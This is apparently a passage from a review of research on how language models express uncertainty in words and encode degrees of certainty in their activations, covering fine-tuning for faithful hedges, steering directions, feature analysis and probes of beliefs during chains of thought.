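The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Earlier work had found that telling a model it has excellent awareness of its own uncertainty brings its hedges, as people would read them, closer to its confidence. But when Liu and Cohan tried such a prompt on four models, the hedges' values moved even closer together as a side effect. The spread for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

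Eikema and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express Their Uncertainty*, instead fine-tune the model on its own answers. With the bridge as an example, the method works like this:

1. The model answers the question many times. Suppose that 14 of 20 answers are "1932" and six are "1934".
2. The share of answers that agree serves as the confidence, so it is 0.7 for "1932" and 0.3 for "1934".
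3. A program adds a hedge that matches each share. "1932" becomes "It likely opened in 1932", and "1934" becomes "It possibly opened in 1934".
4. The researchers repeat this for many questions and fine-tune the model on the hedged answers.

The method doesn't require known correct answers, because it teaches the model only to report how consistent its answers are. After training, the model can hedge a single answer appropriately without repeated sampling. Eikema and colleagues found that the training substantially improved faithfulness and left accuracy about the same. The method can't help with consistent errors, so if all 20 answers contain the same wrong date, the model learns to state that date without a hedge.

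To measure the gain from such training, researchers need a score that reflects more than luck. Liu and Cohan describe the usual score, in which a judge rates how decisive each sentence sounds, from 0 to 1. An answer's faithfulness is one minus the average gap between this rating and the model's confidence. A sentence with "likely" is rated about 0.71, so if the model's confidence is 1.00, the sentence's faithfulness is about 0.71.

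A model that is usually sure could do well on this score by never hedging. To prevent that, researchers group the answers by confidence and give each group equal weight. A perfectly faithful model then gets 1, while a model that always sounds completely certain gets about 0.5, because its score for each answer equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 over the groups.

Pham and Tran leave the language model as it is and train a small network to choose the hedges. In six separate runs, the model first writes out its knowledge as short notes. The network estimates the probability that each note is true, partly from how many runs produced it. In tests, these estimates were off by about 1 to 5 percentage points on average. Asking the model to check each note by itself was much less informative. A network trained on Qwen's notes worked poorly on Llama's, so each model needed its own.

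The hedge does not express the probability alone, because the system also considers how useful a note would be. If a note would help answer the question, the network doubles its odds before choosing a phrase. A useful note with a probability of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1, which become 2 to 1, so the system treats it as two-thirds certain. The phrases therefore cover these ranges for useful notes:

| Phrase | Confidence after the adjustment | Estimated probability that the note is true |
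|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" | 0.8 or more | 67% or more |
| "I believe" | 0.5 to 0.8 | 33% to 67% |
| "I am not sure, but possibly" | below 0.5 | below 33% |

The accuracies of the final answers, from 28.3% for "possibly" to 79.9% for "confident", all fall within these ranges. But people in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey took "we believe" to mean about 75%, far above the accuracy of answers with "I believe" (42%) or "likely" (51%). The hedges are in the right order but too strong for an ordinary reader. A system meant to inform people would have to leave out the adjustment or choose weaker phrases.

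The hedges helped the language model, which reads the notes before it answers. When Pham and Tran marked every note "I am confident" instead, the score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) fell by 7.1 points for Qwen and 9.3 for Llama. Llama's score fell most when the retrieved facts were wrong, from −4.1 to −32.7. With the network's hedges, 2% to 3% of the notes were both false and marked as confident, compared with 20% to 28% without them.

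## How degrees of certainty are encoded inside models

A model that writes "is" where the evidence supports only "possibly" may still distinguish the two internally. In that case only the wording is wrong, and a program could read the right degree of certainty from inside the network. This would require the model to represent certainty internally on a graded scale and to use that scale when it draws conclusions.

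Researchers look for such scales in activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes on the way to its next token. Each layer of the network produces one list per token, which in Llama 3.1 8B contains 4,096 numbers. A common way to find a distinction in these lists is to subtract averages:

1. Researchers collect two sets of sentences that differ in one respect, such as whether they describe probable or impossible events.
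2. They run the model on every sentence and record the activation at the last token in one layer.
3. They average the activations of each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is called a direction.
4. To score a new sentence, they multiply each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the products.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for probable events and (1, 2) for impossible ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1). A new sentence's score is the dot product of its activation with this direction. A sentence with the activation (4, 2) scores 8 − 2 = 6 and one with (2, 3) scores 4 − 3 = 1, so the first counts as more probable.

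High classification accuracy shows that the activations contain the distinction, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations, then observe how the output changes.

### Probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 sets of short event descriptions in four categories. They asked 149 people to sort the descriptions and another 50 to rate how likely the events were:

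| Category | "Chilling a drink using ..." | Answers that matched the category | Average rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

People mostly told impossible events from inconceivable ones but rated both as about equally unlikely, so the categories aren't simply four grades of likelihood.

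Hu and colleagues then measured the probability that five language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, assigned to each ending. The average probability fell from category to category in the order of the table. A program that only counted word sequences in a huge collection of text could not separate the four categories, so the models had learned more than which phrases are common. During the training of another model, OLMo 7B, the last distinction to appear was between improbable and impossible events, which young children also have trouble telling apart.

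Sentence probability is still a poor measure of how likely an event is, because it also depends on word choice. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used the same descriptions to find directions for each pair of categories, and tested them on three other datasets. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified sentences at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. Smaller models gave mixed results. The directions also worked on sentences designed to mislead, where sentence probability systematically failed. One example is "The scientific research was funded by the microscope", which is nonsense made of related words.

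The directions also reflect differences of degree. Lepori and colleagues used three of them to predict how many people would call an event possible, and compared the results with predictions from sentence probability. These are some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B:

| "Someone is about to ..." | People who said "possible" | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
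| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions fitted the human answers better across all three datasets that included them. A sentence's position along the direction from improbable to probable also correlated well with people's ratings of likelihood.

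This is good evidence of an internal scale, but the scale measures how plausible an event is, not how much certainty the text expresses. "The tenant might have left in May" and "the tenant must have left in May" describe the same ordinary event with different degrees of certainty. If a reliable witness says someone certainly stayed awake for five days, the stated certainty is high but the event is implausible. A model that treats "likely" as weaker when the statement is false may be failing to separate these two quantities, but the experiments with directions don't test this.

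The steering results are preliminary. When Lepori and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B toward impossible events, its continuations of "Someone fed the child with a" changed from "spoon" and "bottle of milk" to "new song" and "snake". Steering toward improbable events had less effect, and the model still generated text about measuring furniture with a tape measure. They compared steered text only with unsteered text, so general disruption of the model may explain some of the stranger continuations.

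### How uncertain an answer sounds

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of a model's own hedges. They gave models short factual questions and had a larger model rate how uncertain each answer sounded. They subtracted the average activation for questions with the most certain-sounding answers from the average for questions with the least certain-sounding answers. Adding the resulting direction made answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction found with one set of questions also worked on two others.

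How uncertain the answers sounded often didn't match the model's own confidence, estimated by sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings varied. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty was 0.59 on one set of questions but only 0.05 on another. Ji and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding the direction whenever a detector flagged an answer as a likely error, with more force the larger the mismatch. The share of confident errors fell by about 30% on average:

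| Model | Confident errors, before and after | Errors of any kind, after | Refusals, before and after | Right answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 25.7% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 35.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 43.1% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 27.0% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

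Before steering, nearly all errors were confident. Steering reduced Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors by 10.1 percentage points, with a net shift of 6.7 points to refusals and 3.4 to hedged errors. It changed how the models presented their answers, or whether they answered at all, but no model gave more correct answers.

Some of the improvement didn't depend on which direction was used. On one set of questions, a random direction reduced Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, almost as much as the proper direction, which reduced them to 19.0%. The proper direction was clearly better on the other two sets. On one of them, it reduced confident errors from 40.2% to 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for a random direction.

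In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a similar mismatch for confidence stated as a percentage. One direction tracked how often a model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another tracked the confidence it stated. Their cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Steering along the second direction raised Mistral 7B's average stated confidence on the same mathematics problems from 23% to 99%. The separation depends somewhat on the method, since subtracting averages gave a similarity of up to 0.26. When the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the two directions partly opposed each other.

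A model's stated confidence may reflect whether it will commit to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had models answer questions, rate their confidence, and then decide separately whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings generally predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In Gemma 4 31B, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed the model's later decisions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering just after the answer changed the confidence rating the model gave later, which suggests that the model had stored its confidence before stating it. These directions therefore affect more than tone, but they concern the model's answers, not the certainty of the premises it reads.

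### Features behind "might"

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi come closer to studying inference in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (August 2026). They gave Qwen3 4B the stories about hidden objects that Li and colleagues had used to test the choice between "must" and "may". In stories that left more than one box possible, the model was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its certainty from 1 to 5.

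To look inside the model, Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders, which break down a layer's computation into many separate features. They picked the 20 leading features that were more active in uncertain stories and also pushed the next word toward "might" or "could". Changing these features had the following effects:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Amplify them 2.5 times in 34 wrongly certain answers | 32 answers became hedged |
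| Suppress them in correctly hedged answers | correct hedging fell from 99% to 0% |
| Amplify them 3 times in 82 answers that should have been "I don't know" | 30 answers became "I don't know" |
| Amplify them 3 times in 241 wrong ratings of 5 | 1 rating fell below 5 |

Changing random features had no such effect, and suppressing the 20 leading features for certainty didn't make the model hedge. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the default in this model, and that a small group of features has to override it to produce a hedge. This would explain why hedges are easily lost, at least in this small model with reasoning switched off.

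The experiment shows that the model uses these features to choose between "is" and "might". The researchers selected the features partly because they push the model toward "might", so their effect on that word is unsurprising. Their effect on "I don't know" is better evidence that they represent something more general. But the results could be explained without any degree of certainty between "might" and "is", such as "probably". The researchers also amplified the features only in answers they already knew were wrong, which a system in ordinary use wouldn't know.

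A further test used probable and improbable events from the descriptions by Hu and colleagues. Amplifying the features changed "can" to "could" in the model's answer about whether someone could start a fire using kindling, although the answer is plainly yes. For chopping a carrot with a sword, "it's certainly possible" became "an unusual and impractical scenario", which is true but replaces a correct answer about possibility with a remark about practicality. Stronger amplification made answers about improbable events progressively less certain, while the effect on probable events leveled off immediately. The features' effect therefore depends on how plausible an event is, but amplifying them can also add unjustified doubt.

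### Beliefs during a chain of thought

A model can change its answer during a chain of thought, and researchers have tried to track such changes with probes, which are small programs trained here to predict the model's final answer from its activations. An early attempt used simple arithmetic questions and Qwen1.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For most of the chain, the probes did barely better than chance, and they became reliable only around the point where the model calculated the answer. When the model generated new continuations from partway through a chain, it usually reached the same answer, so the outcome was often predictable even though the probes could not predict it.

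Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, had more success probing two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Single-token probes again performed near chance, but probes that combined information from all the tokens so far worked well, so the earlier failure may have been partly due to the type of probe. On fairly easy questions, these probes could often identify the final answer near the start of the chain of thought, long before another model could infer it from the text. On difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became detectable by the probes only gradually, at about the same rate as it became clear from the text.

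The probes' confidence was well calibrated. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the easier questions as soon as a probe was 95% confident, they kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking were about half as common in chains where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. But these remarks tended to follow a shift in the probe's reading in some cases and precede it in others, so a "wait" in the text doesn't reliably mark when a belief changes.

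A probe that seems to detect a model's belief may only be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed Qwen3.5 4B's activations just before its reasoning named a wrong candidate. The probe identified the candidate about to be named 97% of the time (chance was 23%), but the final answer only 22% of the time (chance was 19%). By contrast, in Qwen3 8B with reasoning switched on, a probe that used the whole preceding text read the final answer more strongly than the next candidate. This second set-up resembles the one in *Reasoning Theater*, so the result makes that paper's findings more credible. But Han and colleagues changed the model, the questions and the probe together, so their comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

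Even a perfect probe of this kind would measure the model's own confidence in its final answer, not the certainty that the answer states.

### From strings of letters to hedged premises

The clearest evidence that models hold graded beliefs and use them comes from strings of letters. Suppose a machine is permanently in one of two modes, each with a probability of 0.5. In mode 1 it prints F 90% of the time and Q otherwise, and in mode 2 it prints F 20% of the time and Q otherwise. After one F, the probability of mode 1 is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. If a Q follows, that probability falls to 0.36. An ideal predictor would keep updating it, because the next letter depends on the mode.

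In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long strings from 40 more complicated machines, whose hidden modes also change over time. Simple probes recovered the correct probabilities of the modes from the activations, explaining 83% to 99% of their variation at the best layer. Balcells and colleagues then replaced the part of the activation that the probes had identified. The models predicted about as well as before when the replacement encoded the correct probabilities, but much worse when it encoded unrelated ones, so they used this information in their predictions.

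The models typically needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before their predictions settled, whereas a report may state a premise once, in a few words. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that probes could recover beliefs before and after an update in models trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant. It could not establish whether the models' predictions depended on those beliefs.

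Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, studied how models represent hedges in the input. They gave three very small models pairs of prompts. Each pair had the same sentence with a gap and the same two options, such as "must" and "might", and differed only in the final letter, "A" or "B", which selected one option. The distance between the activations for the two prompts grew from layer to layer, which Sridhar and colleagues take as a sign that deeper layers encode uncertainty. But the distance may largely reflect the difference between the letters, and it doesn't show that the models place "might" below "must" on any scale.

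For a stronger test, researchers could put "might", "probably", "almost certainly" and "must" into the same premises and look for a direction that ranks them correctly for both plausible and implausible events. They could then steer the model along that direction and ask it questions like those of Hasan and colleagues. If the premise is "Savir might be at the party", steering moderately toward certainty should make the model accept that Savir is probably there, but not that he is certainly there. If steering changed the wording of the model's answers but not which conclusions it accepted, the direction would control tone rather than inference.
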